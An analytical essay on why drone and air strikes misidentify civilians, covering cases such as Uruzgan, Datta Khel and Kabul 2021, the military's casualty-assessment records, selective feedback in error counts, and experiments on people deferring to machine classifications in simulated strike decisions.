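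The attackers at Takhar were looking for a particular person and mistook someone else for him, whereas those at Uruzgan misjudged what a group of strangers was doing. Phone analysis makes mistaken identity easy because the records identify only a selector, such as a phone number, and somebody has to decide whose it is. For example, if a Taliban commander under surveillance stops using his phone, an analyst might wrongly conclude that he has switched to the number of an old friend he often called. Every call and journey the friend makes would then go into the commander's file.

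From then on, the surveillance can work perfectly and still lead to the wrong man, because a drone crew can follow the phone, see someone carrying it and kill him. The video and the phone signal show only that this man has this phone, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the name on the file is right. In Amanullah's case, a Taliban past would also have made some suspicious contacts unsurprising, whether or not he was still fighting.

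At Uruzgan, people inside the system had doubts but failed to pass them on to the right person. Most of the evidence that could have saved Amanullah was outside the phone data, among people who knew who he was and that he had left the war, so analysts who collected more of the same phone records would only have learned more about the wrong man. Clark's subtitle refers to the "parallel worlds" of US intelligence and Afghanistan, and she warns that the legality of killing named people depends on whether the intelligence is accurate.

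### Datta Khel, March 2011

The CIA strike at Datta Khel hit a gathering that villagers described as a *jirga* and US officials took for a group of militants. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks, found that the meeting had begun on March 16 and was about payment for the right to mine chromite. The men sat on the ground in two adjacent circles in an open field near the bazaar. A drone killed four or five people elsewhere in the area that day. The men met again the next morning, and missiles hit them at about 10:45.

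According to VICE, the CIA also believed that Taliban militants were in a nearby compound, which may have made the gathering look more suspicious. But the men sat together in the open in daylight, which was evidence that they were not militants. Militants who knew that drones were overhead, and that one had killed people the day before, would have had good reason to avoid meeting that way.

Pakistan's army knew about the meeting beforehand. Brigadier Abdullah Dogar, its commander in the area, said his forces had received the request ten days earlier, according to a Bureau of Investigative Journalism article reposted by Informed Comment (2012). His account does not establish whether anyone told the CIA. Relations between allies may matter as much as cameras in such a case, because video could not have shown what the men were discussing.

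Estimates of the death toll differ slightly. Democracy Now!'s *Up to 40 Pakistani Civilians Killed in U.S. Drone Strike* (2011) gave the early figure in its title, and Forensic Architecture counted at least 43 civilians. Airwars quotes a local farmer, Gul Ahmed, who said there were 42 caskets at the funeral and supplied the victims' names. The Associated Press's list of 42 named civilians probably came from him, so it should not count as independent confirmation of his figure. By early 2012 the Bureau had identified 24 of the dead by name.

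There were probably some militants at the meeting. Long War Journal's *US Predators strike again in al Qaeda stronghold of Datta Khel* (2011) relayed an Associated Press report that the strike had killed Sharabat Khan, a senior lieutenant of a local Taliban commander, and several foreign fighters. Dogar also thought that one or two Taliban might have been there. This does little to settle the dispute, because villagers negotiating with the Taliban about a mine would also have had Taliban sitting with them. The two versions of events differ on who the other 40 or so men were, and the names, the funeral and the Pakistani commander's account all support the villagers' version.

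Pakistan's army chief condemned the strike within a day, and reporters and local people later documented who had died. US intelligence officials never accepted that any of the dead were civilians, but presented no comparable evidence in public.

### The hostages, January 2015

In January 2015, a CIA strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan killed Ahmad Farouq, an American al-Qaeda leader, and two hostages. The hostages were Warren Weinstein, an American development expert whom militants had abducted in Lahore in 2011, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker they had held since 2012. News On 6 (2015) relayed a CBS report that the CIA had carried out two strikes that month, on the 14th and the 19th. The other strike killed Adam Gadahn, another American member of al-Qaeda.

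The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* said there had been "no reason to believe either hostage was present". Dooley and Martinez (2015), in *Obama*, reported that the government had believed no civilians were there. These beliefs differ, because an agency can lack any sign of a hostage without having evidence that none is present.

The longer a crew watches a compound, the less likely most people inside are to go unseen. If someone there has a 20% chance of appearing outdoors on any given day, he has only about an 11% chance of staying out of sight for ten days, so ten days without a sighting are evidence that he is not there. But kidnappers have good reason to keep a hostage indoors. If he never goes outside, the video will look the same whether he is there or not, however long the crew watches. The crew may still become more confident each day, even though it has learned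 nothing about whether a hostage is inside.

No screener's doubts appear to have been lost in this case. DW's *Western hostages killed in 'counterterror' op* reports that President Obama said the strike was "fully consistent" with the rules. The government itself concluded "with high confidence" that it had killed the two hostages, and announced this on April 23, about three months after the strike. Obama took responsibility and ordered a full review. The US had been looking for both hostages, so intelligence agencies had to find out what had happened to them. They would have had less reason to ask about an unknown Pakistani servant in the same building.

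### Kabul, August 2021

On August 26, 2021, while the US was evacuating people from Kabul, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and more than 100 Afghan civilians at the airport. US commanders feared another attack. According to Roll Call (2021), several intelligence reports concerned a white Toyota Corolla loaded with explosives.

Three days later, a military team in Qatar began following a white Corolla through Kabul. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* calls the team a strike cell, a group that finds targets and directs attacks on them. The team watched Ahmadi for about eight hours, then killed him and nine members of his family with a Hellfire missile. CIVIC, which campaigns to protect civilians in war, lists the names and ages of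 the dead. Seven of the ten were children, and the youngest was two.

The white car was weak evidence because white Corollas are common in Kabul. If the city had 5,000 of them and the intelligence about one of them was completely right, a white Corolla chosen at random would have had a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the bomber's. The cell presumably had other reasons for choosing Ahmadi's. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, later said the decision rested on "reasonable certainty", according to Associated Press' *Pentagon reverses itself, says drone strike only killed civilians*. This is a lower standard than the "near certainty" the government had required for planned strikes in Yemen and Somalia. McKenzie described this attack as self-defence.

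At first the Pentagon presented the strike as a success. General Taylor told reporters the next day that the missile had hit an imminent threat from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, and that significant secondary explosions had followed (Rev, *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30*, 2021). General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called it "a righteous strike", according to the military news site Coffee or Die. Officials who believed the car held a bomb expected to see a second explosion. ABC News reported that McKenzie later attributed the explosion to a propane tank.

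Pentagon officials defended the Kabul strike for days and changed their account only after journalists had investigated and raised doubts about it (Associated Press, *Pentagon reverses itself, calls deadly Kabul strike an error*, 2021). On September 17 McKenzie admitted that all of the dead were civilians and called the strike a "tragic mistake".

The command responsible for the Kabul drone strike carried out the first review. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a second review from outside that chain of command. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led it, and his team interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). In November he attributed the mistake to execution errors, communication breakdowns, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief.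 He found no violation of the laws of war and no criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes his description of an "aggregate process breakdown" in which many people had a part.

Said's team had the same data as the strike cell. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reported that the team found evidence of a child in the video from two minutes before the attack. Said acknowledged that his team could study the data for weeks, while the strike cell had only hours. The reviewers also knew that children had died, so they knew what to look for. An attentive person watching the video live might therefore have missed the evidence.

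The Pentagon classified the full report, so outsiders cannot tell which of Ahmadi's actions the cell misread, or how much weight it gave them. The Intercept (2021) concluded that the evidence for strikes like this one is often "razor thin". Confirmation bias can explain why the cell held on to its belief for so long, but the belief also came from intelligence from the ground that McKenzie admitted was wrong. Stars and Stripes (2021) adds a heightened sense of threat to the causes that Said named. Thirteen of their colleagues had died three days earlier, so the people in the cell had an obvious reason to fear missing a bomber more than killing an innocent driver.

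### How ordinary acts became evidence

Fighters pray at dawn, drive across cities and meet with other men, but so do millions of other people. In the odds formula for weighing a sign, these acts multiply the odds that someone is a fighter by about one, so they should barely change a watcher's opinion.

Confirmation bias leads a strike cell to treat ambiguous behavior as evidence, and the error grows with repetition. Suppose the cell starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a driver is a bomber, or about a 9% chance. It then watches him make ten stops that a bomber and an aid worker are equally likely to make. The chance should still be 9%. But if the cell makes the small, reasonable-seeming mistake of treating each stop as one and a half times as likely for a bomber, its estimate rises to 85% after those ten stops and above 99% after twenty.

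The drone crew at Uruzgan treated visible rifles as proof of a threat, and when they saw no rifles, they treated that as proof that the travellers were hiding them. If seeing a weapon is evidence that someone is a threat, not seeing one must be at least slight evidence that he isn't. The crew made the same mistake about the convoy's route, which looked to them like an attack when it led towards the troops and like flanking when it turned away.

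The words people used helped settle the classification early. At the start of the night the crew spoke of "individuals" and "passengers", and later of "MAMs", short for military-age males. McHale recommended banning the term because it had come to imply hostility, and McChrystal agreed. The Army's later guidance also warned that a word like "flanking" can carry an unfounded assumption about what people intend, even though it sounds like a description of how vehicles are moving.

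These habits may be just as common in strikes that hit the right people. If crews call every group of men "MAMs", the term will appear in the records of all strikes, and an investigator who reads only the records of bad strikes could easily take it for the cause. Uruzgan is a better test because different people watched the same video at the same time. In *Eyes in the Sky*, Gregory writes that the officers in Kandahar did not see the vehicles as hostile. In his later, fuller account, the captain on duty that morning thought the occupants probably were hostile, but he noticed that they were moving away, was unsure that the rules allowed an attack, and sent for the lawyer. The Kandahar officers reached a safer decision without being convinced that the travellers were innocent.

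### How doubts disappeared between teams

At Uruzgan, people passed on warnings of danger faster than doubts. The commander in Khod asked for helicopters in case fighting broke out. By the time his request reached the helicopter base, it had become an emergency call for troops already in contact with the enemy, and the crews took off about half an hour later. One crew reported on the way that it was responding to trucks with "heavy weapons", although nobody had identified any in the convoy.

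Doubts were much harder to pass on. To tell the commander about the plan to stop the convoy, the officers in Kandahar would have had to type a message to the drone crew. The pilot would then have had to radio the air controller, asking for the commander to switch on his satellite phone, before Kandahar could call him. If each of three people in such a chain passes on a message 80% of the time, it arrives only about half the time. The officers had not started this process, because they thought they had plenty of time.

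The pilot also had a reason for being slow to pass on doubts. He told investigators that treating the convoy as a possible flanking force was "the most conservative call" because it kept the troops on the ground safe. A former brigade commander on McHale's team took "conservative" to mean holding fire. Both uses make sense, but the pilot was trying to avoid missing a real threat, while holding fire guards against a false alarm. Nobody in the pilot's position had the specific job of preventing false alarms.

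The Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* later summarised the case by saying that the pilot and the Army captain who called in the attack had disregarded the analysts' warnings about children. This is too harsh on the captain, who had heard first of "possible children" and then of one adolescent, and had never heard that the screeners thought the convoy was leaving. The same article concerns a drone strike in Helmand province that killed US troops and involved people at four locations, including Nevada, Indiana and California.

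The screeners' supervisor in Florida had doubled the number of analysts at every position that night because there was so much to watch. This did not solve the problem. The extra analysts could help spot a child, but all their warnings still went through the same chat room to the same crew. When the first vehicle exploded, one screener was asking when the helicopters would arrive.

### Why more surveillance did not correct the first belief

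McHale's report credited the commander at Uruzgan with "tactical patience" for waiting several hours before attacking. But the drone crew had an explanation for almost everything the travellers did, so the wait mostly gave the crew more behaviour to interpret in the same way.

Cowan needed only a few minutes because he asked questions whose answers could count against an attack. A convoy on its way to fight should have been getting closer to the troops, but this one was getting further away. The commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while a helicopter pilot estimated about three hours. Stopping and questioning the travellers, as planned, would have been an even better test, because armed fighters would have reacted very differently from families on their way to a doctor.

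Such tests are not always available. In Kabul the strike cell feared a bomb might go off at the airport at any moment, and stopping a suspected car bomb is dangerous for everyone nearby. The CIA could not easily send anyone to question the men at Datta Khel, though it might have asked the Pakistani army what the meeting was for. Eight more hours of video would not have supplied the useful information in either case.

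Officials can also keep believing their first judgment after a strike. In Kabul, they took the second explosion as proof that they had hit a car bomb, and without further inquiry the military would have recorded the death of a terrorist. Hina Shamsi of the ACLU said that public attention set this strike apart from many others in Afghanistan. Ahmadi died in a capital full of journalists, who could visit his home and talk to his relatives and his American employer. If he had been killed in a remote valley in Uruzgan, the Pentagon's August 30 account might well have remained the official one.

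## What 1,300 military casualty assessments show about feedback

The Pentagon corrected its account of the Kabul strike because journalists could reach the house. In most places a correction can come only from a casualty assessment, the military's own review of a report that a strike harmed civilians. For years the public saw little more than one-sentence summaries of these reviews.

The journalist Azmat Khan began requesting the full files in March 2017 and later sued for them. She received 1,311 of at least 2,866. They concern airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, when a US-led coalition was fighting the Islamic State (ISIS). *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), her New York Times investigation, compares the files with what she found at more than 100 strike sites.

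The files cover bombs from crewed aircraft as well as missiles from drones, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate for drones, let alone for signature strikes. But the people choosing the targets had a similar task. They had to decide with "reasonable certainty" whether unnamed people, or a building, belonged to the enemy, and they worked mostly from video and patchy intelligence. The files also show what happened after they made mistakes, and there is no public record of this for the CIA.

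### What the reviewers found and how they looked

The military calls a report "credible" if it judges that a strike more likely than not caused civilian casualties. It found 216 of the 1,311 reports credible, or about 16%. The low share alone does not prove that the reviews were poor, because other forces were bombing and shelling the same cities, and some reports were probably duplicates or wrong.

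In more than half of the rejected cases, reviewers found either no record of a matching strike or too many possible matches. They closed about another quarter because the report lacked a detail such as a specific location. The military therefore rejected most reports because it had failed to connect them to a strike, and few because it had examined a strike and found nobody harmed.

Investigators visited the site in one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. The files contain one "possible violation" of the rules of engagement, which concerned the procedure for identifying a target, but no finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. Reviewers recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the credible cases, and only a quarter of those cases included any further review, recommendation or lesson.

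The lack of disciplinary action is easier to defend than the lack of lessons. Captain Bill Urban, the spokesman for US Central Command, told Khan that an honest mistake made on the best available information is not in itself a reason to punish anyone. But the military can learn from a mistake even when nobody is at fault. In one case, reviewers concluded that an alleged explosives factory was probably a cotton gin, then decided against a full investigation because it would not "illuminate any new information or lessons learned".

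The forms also have no boxes for the causes of an error, which makes it hard to count causes across cases. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, tried to count them for a 2018 study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Defense University. He told Khan that almost none of his findings made it into the report.

### Tokhar

Shortly before 3 a.m. on July 19, 2016, US special operations forces bombed the outskirts of Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. A task force had been watching a large group of people 2 km from where US-backed forces were fighting ISIS, and believed they were ISIS fighters. It saw them travel in pickup trucks to three places where it believed there were no civilians, and concluded that they were assembling for a counterattack. It bombed the three "staging areas" and five vehicles, and reported killing 85 fighters.

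Reports of heavy civilian losses appeared online almost immediately. The task force then carried out a full investigation of its own strike and concluded that 7 to 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died. It found no negligence, judged its procedures "sufficient for continued operations" and recommended no further action.

Khan went to Tokhar in December 2018. Survivors told her that every night for a month, some 200 villagers had walked to four houses on the outer edge of the hamlet, as far as possible from the fighting. They had noticed drones overhead for weeks and found them reassuring because they assumed the coalition knew they were there. Khan documented the names of the dead in each house and found that more than 120 civilians had been killed.

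People who gather after dark in a few buildings near a front line may be fighters preparing an attack or families looking for shelter. A month of video would have helped tell them apart, because fighters massing for a counterattack are unlikely to gather in the same houses every night and then leave. If the drones that villagers noticed were recording, somebody could have used the footage to test the task force's theory.

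If Khan's count is even roughly right, the task force badly misjudged both how many people it killed and who they were. Its figures of 85 fighters and at most 24 civilians add up to 109 deaths, fewer than the civilian deaths alone in her count. The survivors' account does not prove that there were no fighters in Tokhar, and bereaved families may have had reasons to leave some fighters out.

The Tokhar strike received a much more thorough review than most, but it was still recorded mainly as a successful attack on a staging area. Anyone who used the file to learn what an ISIS staging area looks like, or to train a model to find one, would be relying on an unverified label.

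### Why the files contain so few misidentifications

Khan's visits produced a different picture of what had gone wrong:

| | Military's files | Sites Khan visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification was a factor | 4% of cases | 17% of cases |
| Failure to detect civilians was a factor | about 20% of cases | 37% of cases |
| Children were among the dead or injured | 27% of cases | 62% of cases |

If the 4% refers to the 216 credible cases, it amounts to about nine strikes. Khan located the exact impact area and found witnesses for 35 of the strikes that the military had deemed credible, so her 17% amounts to six. Six in 35 is compatible with a true share of about 8% to 33%, and she did not choose the sites at random. Even so, the bottom of that range is twice the military's 4%. Misidentification also accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries at the sites she visited.

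The share was higher still in Afghanistan. In a 2018 paper for the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation that works for the US government, Lewis attributed about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces there to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant just after a firefight. Drones posed ten times the risk to civilians in Afghanistan that crewed aircraft did, which CNA attributed to factors in the targeting process that planners had failed to recognise.

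Mistakes may have been different in the war against ISIS, which involved far more bombing of cities. Lewis and a colleague offered another explanation in a dissenting footnote to the 2018 study. They wrote that with few troops on the ground, one should expect "systematic undercounting" of misidentifications in military reports.

The video helps explain why reviewers would miss this kind of error in particular. More than half of the credible cases involved someone who entered the target area after the crew had fired, such as a man pushing a cart down a road in Mosul. These people accounted for only 10% of the civilian casualties the military acknowledged, but a reviewer could see them on the video and tell that they were not the target. When a crew bombs a house full of civilians believing it is an ISIS headquarters, the video shows the intended building collapsing, so the strike looks like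 a success.

### How selective feedback works

Selective feedback means that decision-makers learn the truth about a decision only when the decision itself or an outsider reveals it. Readers can follow this process in the files from the moment of a strike.

Suppose a crew kills a man it believes to be a fighter. Its report lists one enemy killed. An aircraft may film the aftermath, but it does so to check whether the weapon destroyed its target. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), a law article based on the same files, points out that nobody has the job of looking for dead civilians at this stage. A high-ranking official told Khan that inside the military "you would almost never know" that you had misidentified a target.

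A man recorded as an enemy remains one in the records unless somebody objects. The unit may notice a possible mistake on its own video, but most of the assessments began with reports from the monitoring group Airwars. Airwars relies heavily on local news and social media, so deaths are more likely to be reported in places with working phones and an internet connection. In Barang, a hamlet in southern Afghanistan where most people had never spoken to a journalist, Khan visited 15 households and found that they had lost an average of five civilian members each, most of them to airstrikes. The Pentagon's press releases mentioned none of these incidents.

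Reviewers then check the objection against a list of questions, and a single "no" closes the case. They look for a matching entry in the strike logs, but one officer warned that a log was "not accurate" and that nobody should use it to identify strikes. For the cotton gin, the military gave Airwars coordinates more than 100 km from the place described in its own file. According to GIJN's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths*, reviewers dropped a claim of 30 deaths in the Mosul neighbourhood of Siha because they could not find the neighbourhood, which Google Maps lists as "Sihah".

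Information from outsiders often made no difference. Piper, Dyke and Varghese (2022), in *Coalition's 'request for information' system in the spotlight*, looked at 70 cases in which the coalition had asked Airwars for more details. Airwars supplied exactly what the coalition asked for in 37 cases, but the coalition accepted responsibility for civilian harm in only three of the 70. It had closed at least 18 cases before the answer arrived, and Piper and colleagues found no sign that it reopened any of them. The coalition presumably asked about the vaguer reports, so three in 70 is probably lower than its usual acceptance rate. But closing a case before the evidence arrives is a fault even if the original report was weak.

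When a case passes the checklist, reviewers usually depend on the military's own video, often the same footage that the crew misinterpreted. A new viewer can still correct the mistake. The task force that bombed the cotton gin thought that white bags there held ammonium nitrate and that flashes after its first strike were bomb ingredients exploding. Reviewers found no sign of the chemical and concluded that the flashes were reflections from a nearby building.

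Reviewers who rely on video of a strike can miss casualties that the camera didn't record. On January 6, 2017, a strike in Mosul's Zerai neighbourhood killed 16 civilians. The video taken afterwards lasted 1 minute and 22 seconds and showed no dead or injured civilians, so the military rejected the report of civilian deaths. It acknowledged the casualties in September 2020, after years of questions from the Times. Rescuers often waited before approaching a bombed building because they feared a second strike, so a short video could easily end before anyone carried out a body.

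An unpublished Defense Department study suggests that this problem was common. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020), the study found that in 90% of the Afghan cases it analysed, the initial assessment from the air had missed civilian casualties that ground forces later discovered. The researchers may have chosen cases in which ground forces had already found casualties, so the figure can't be read as the share of all harmful strikes that aerial reviews miss. Even so, the finding means that a video showing no civilian casualties is weak evidence that there were none.

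There is even less evidence about people who were never attacked. If analysts mistake an ISIS fighter for a farmer and move on, no strike follows and nobody opens a file, so even perfect casualty assessments could not be used to calculate a miss rate.

Named targets are a partial exception, because they can later be found alive. In 2016, US officials said that a strike in Mosul had killed Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for ISIS. Months later, Turkish authorities arrested him as he crossed the border from Syria. Hathaway and Khan found at least four strikes that harmed civilians and in which a high-value target was absent or survived. Errors about unidentified targets can't be discovered this way, because nobody claimed that a particular person had died.

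### How recorded error can fall while true error stays the same

When an error enters the records only after somebody reports it and a reviewer accepts the report, the recorded error rate depends on three things:

recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors reported × share of reports accepted

Suppose a military carries out 1,000 strikes a year and hits the wrong people in 100 of them. In the first year, journalists and local groups report half of these errors. In the second year, the fighting moves to remote areas, and they report only a fifth. Reviewers accept 40% of the reports in both years.

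| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strikes that hit the wrong people | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that outsiders report | 50 | 20 |
| Errors that reviewers accept | 20 | 8 |
| Recorded error rate | 2% | 0.8% |
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |

The recorded rate falls by 60%, and a commander could sincerely believe that targeting had improved. If the number of wrong strikes had doubled to 200 in the second year, the recorded rate would still have fallen, to 1.6%. Conversely, a military that halves its errors but starts investigating them properly may well look worse than before.

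Khan's findings show how much the military's records depended on outside investigators. Journalists or human rights groups had already investigated about 37% of the credible cases on the ground, and in those cases the military's death tolls roughly matched the outside reporting. In the other credible cases, Khan found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged.

The same problem makes improvement harder to prove. From 2009, the NATO force in Afghanistan changed its procedures to protect civilians, partly by studying normal civilian life in an area before an operation. CNA concluded from the available data that the changes reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. That conclusion is more believable than a similar one about Iraq and Syria would be, because there were far more troops in Afghanistan who could discover mistakes. But anyone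 relying on a fall in reported casualties still needs to check that reporting did not fall too.

### The military's reply about access

Captain Urban told Khan that investigators may be unable to visit a strike site or interview people in hostile territory. He added that ISIS lived among civilians and used them as human shields, and that commanders facing a credible threat often lacked time. These are serious points. American reviewers could not have inspected strike sites in Raqqa in 2016, for example, because ISIS controlled the city.

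In *Response to The New York Times’ “Civilian Casualty Files”*, Stephen Renner, a professor at the Air War College, made a broader case for the campaign, stressing that ISIS ruled 10 million people and tortured and murdered civilians as a matter of policy. An Iraqi general or his delegate approved every coalition strike in Iraq, and Iraqi troops in contact with ISIS requested most of them. This context matters a great deal for whether the campaign was justified. But it helps less in explaining the errors, because Khan found misidentification just as often in strikes planned far in advance.

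The access argument also weakens once the front line has moved. After a US bomb killed more than 100 civilians in a Mosul building in March 2017, a military team visited the site, the only such visit in Khan's files. Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* describes 12 investigators spending several weeks on the case. They learned that dozens of people had been sheltering in the building, which neither US nor Iraqi forces had known.

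Older investigations show what the military did when it had better access. *In Search of Answers*, by Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, analysed 228 official investigations of reported civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5% of the cases and visited the site in 16%.

Both shares are far higher than in Khan's files, probably in part because of better access, since the US had large ground forces in Afghanistan and Iraq for much of that period. The two groups are not fully comparable, because the 228 cases were investigations, while most of Khan's 1,311 ended after an initial desk check. Even among the 228, nearly four in five included no interview with a civilian witness.

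Some investigators avoided the danger by asking witnesses to meet them somewhere safer, or by asking local partners to photograph the damage and collect evidence. According to Just Security, those who did neither rarely explained why, and commanders and legal reviewers still accepted their conclusions. Hathaway and Khan report that journalists and others in Iraq and Syria repeatedly tried to put the assessment team in touch with witnesses.

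Lack of access cannot justify the label "non-credible" either, because the military applies that label both to reports that reviewers checked and found false and to reports they could not check. After a report that strikes on al-Bab in Syria had killed 12 civilians in February 2017, a reviewer found three coalition strikes in the area but no video or chat logs for them, and closed the case. A separate "unknown" category would have taken almost no effort to add and would have shown commanders how often they did not know whom they had hit.

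### A field where the truth arrives

In breast cancer screening, doctors eventually learn whether many of the people they did not flag had cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. The researchers randomly assigned each woman's scans either to radiologists supported by AI or to the usual two radiologists without it.

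If the radiologists flag a woman, further tests show whether she has cancer. If they don't, she goes home, but the researchers keep tracking her health. If a doctor diagnoses a cancer before her next screening, the researchers count it as one the screening missed.

This follow-up made it possible to measure the miss rate. Radiologists using AI missed 19.5% of the cancers, while pairs of radiologists without it missed 26.2%. The AI group did not have more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

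Counting later cancers matters because a screening programme can raise its detection rate by finding tiny tumours that would never have harmed anyone. If the extra detections include dangerous cancers, fewer women should fall ill before their next appointment. The 12% drop suggests that they do, but doesn't prove it. The count is imperfect, since some of these cancers will have started growing only after the scan, but it is still far more of a check than the casualty assessments provide.

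Suppose a hospital treated every woman its screening flagged for cancer without confirming the diagnosis, counted each diagnosis as correct unless the woman's family objected, and never followed up with the women it sent home. Its precision would appear to be nearly 100%, and it would not know how many cancers it had missed.

A military cannot follow up everyone its drones have watched, but it can investigate a random sample of its strikes, including those nobody has complained about. Khan and Anand Gopal, a sociologist and journalist, did something close to this in a 2017 investigation, before Khan had obtained most of the files. They examined 103 airstrikes in a sample area of northern Iraq and concluded that one in five had killed a civilian. According to GIJN, this was 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed, which implies an official rate of roughly one strike in 155.

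In his reply to the Times, Renner compared the 216 credible cases with the more than 118,000 munitions that coalition aircraft used through 2019, which makes civilian casualties look very rare. But a single strike can use several munitions, and the 216 cases come from fewer than half of the known assessments. More importantly, his comparison counts a strike as harmless unless someone successfully reported civilian casualties from it.

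Khan and Gopal studied only 103 strikes, so the true share in that area could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%, and other parts of Iraq may have been different. Their figure includes bystanders as well as people mistaken for fighters. But they counted strikes whether or not a complaint had succeeded, and even 13% is about 20 times the official rate.

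## Experiments on people who check a machine's classifications

The military often never learns who a real strike killed. In an experiment, researchers choose the targets and know the correct classification of each one, so they can measure how often a human reviewer catches a classifier's errors. Militaries rely on such reviewers whenever they use a decision support system.

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. A reviewer with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation or fail to act because no alert appeared. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recount two accidents in 2003 in which errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to three deaths. Kahn,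 Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the opposite example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had volunteers play drone operators. The researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 rounds, eight aerial photographs appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then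 chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot's opinion was worthless, because it disagreed with the participant in half the rounds regardless of the right answer. The researchers ran the experiment with students in a laboratory and then with a larger group online:

| | 135 students | 423 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
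| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the rounds with disagreement, the online group's final answers were less accurate than a coin flip. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so over all 12 rounds accuracy fell by about half as much, to roughly 63% and 53%. But agreement also did some harm, because it raised people's confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale even though it was no evidence that they were right.

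The robot's humanlike manner explains little of why people changed their minds. They did so in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that showed its classification in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust, noting that the robot had told participants it could be wrong. But the participants were not foolish to defer, because they were unsure of their own answers and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, they should have deferred to it in every disagreement. Such a robot would have disagreed with a typical student about four times in 12 instead of six, a difference few people would notice. Nobody told the participants which answers were right, so they had almost no way to discover that the advice was random. Analysts who pick out militants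 usually lack that information too.

Participants were more willing to change an answer of "enemy" than one of "ally", so the robot's disagreement was more likely to prevent a strike than to cause one. That is somewhat reassuring, especially as the researchers had told participants that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. But the danger in the experiment was imaginary, whereas the strike cell in Kabul had just lost 13 colleagues to a bomb.

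### Identifying aircraft, in nine countries and at West Point

Holbrook's experiments had no human adviser, so they cannot show whether people deferred to the robot because it was a machine. Horowitz and Kahn had made that comparison in a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of those ten rounds, they then got a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

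Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The human adviser was more persuasive than the AI when both were well tested, but less persuasive when both were still in testing, which suggests that people are more tolerant of an unfinished machine than of an untrained person.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how people's background in AI affected their reliance on it. They combined respondents' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

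The curve is fairly shallow, and its upper end probably depends on few people, since only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. It includes every switch, even those from a wrong answer to a right one. The average respondent got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone at that level loses little by taking advice. The curve therefore shows which respondents rely on AI more, without establishing whether they rely on it too much.

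In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. The cadets also got 77% of practice answers correct, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had more reason to trust their own judgment. The gap in switching remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. It may be due to military training, but it may also be due to who West Point admits or to the three years between the surveys, during which AI became much more familiar.

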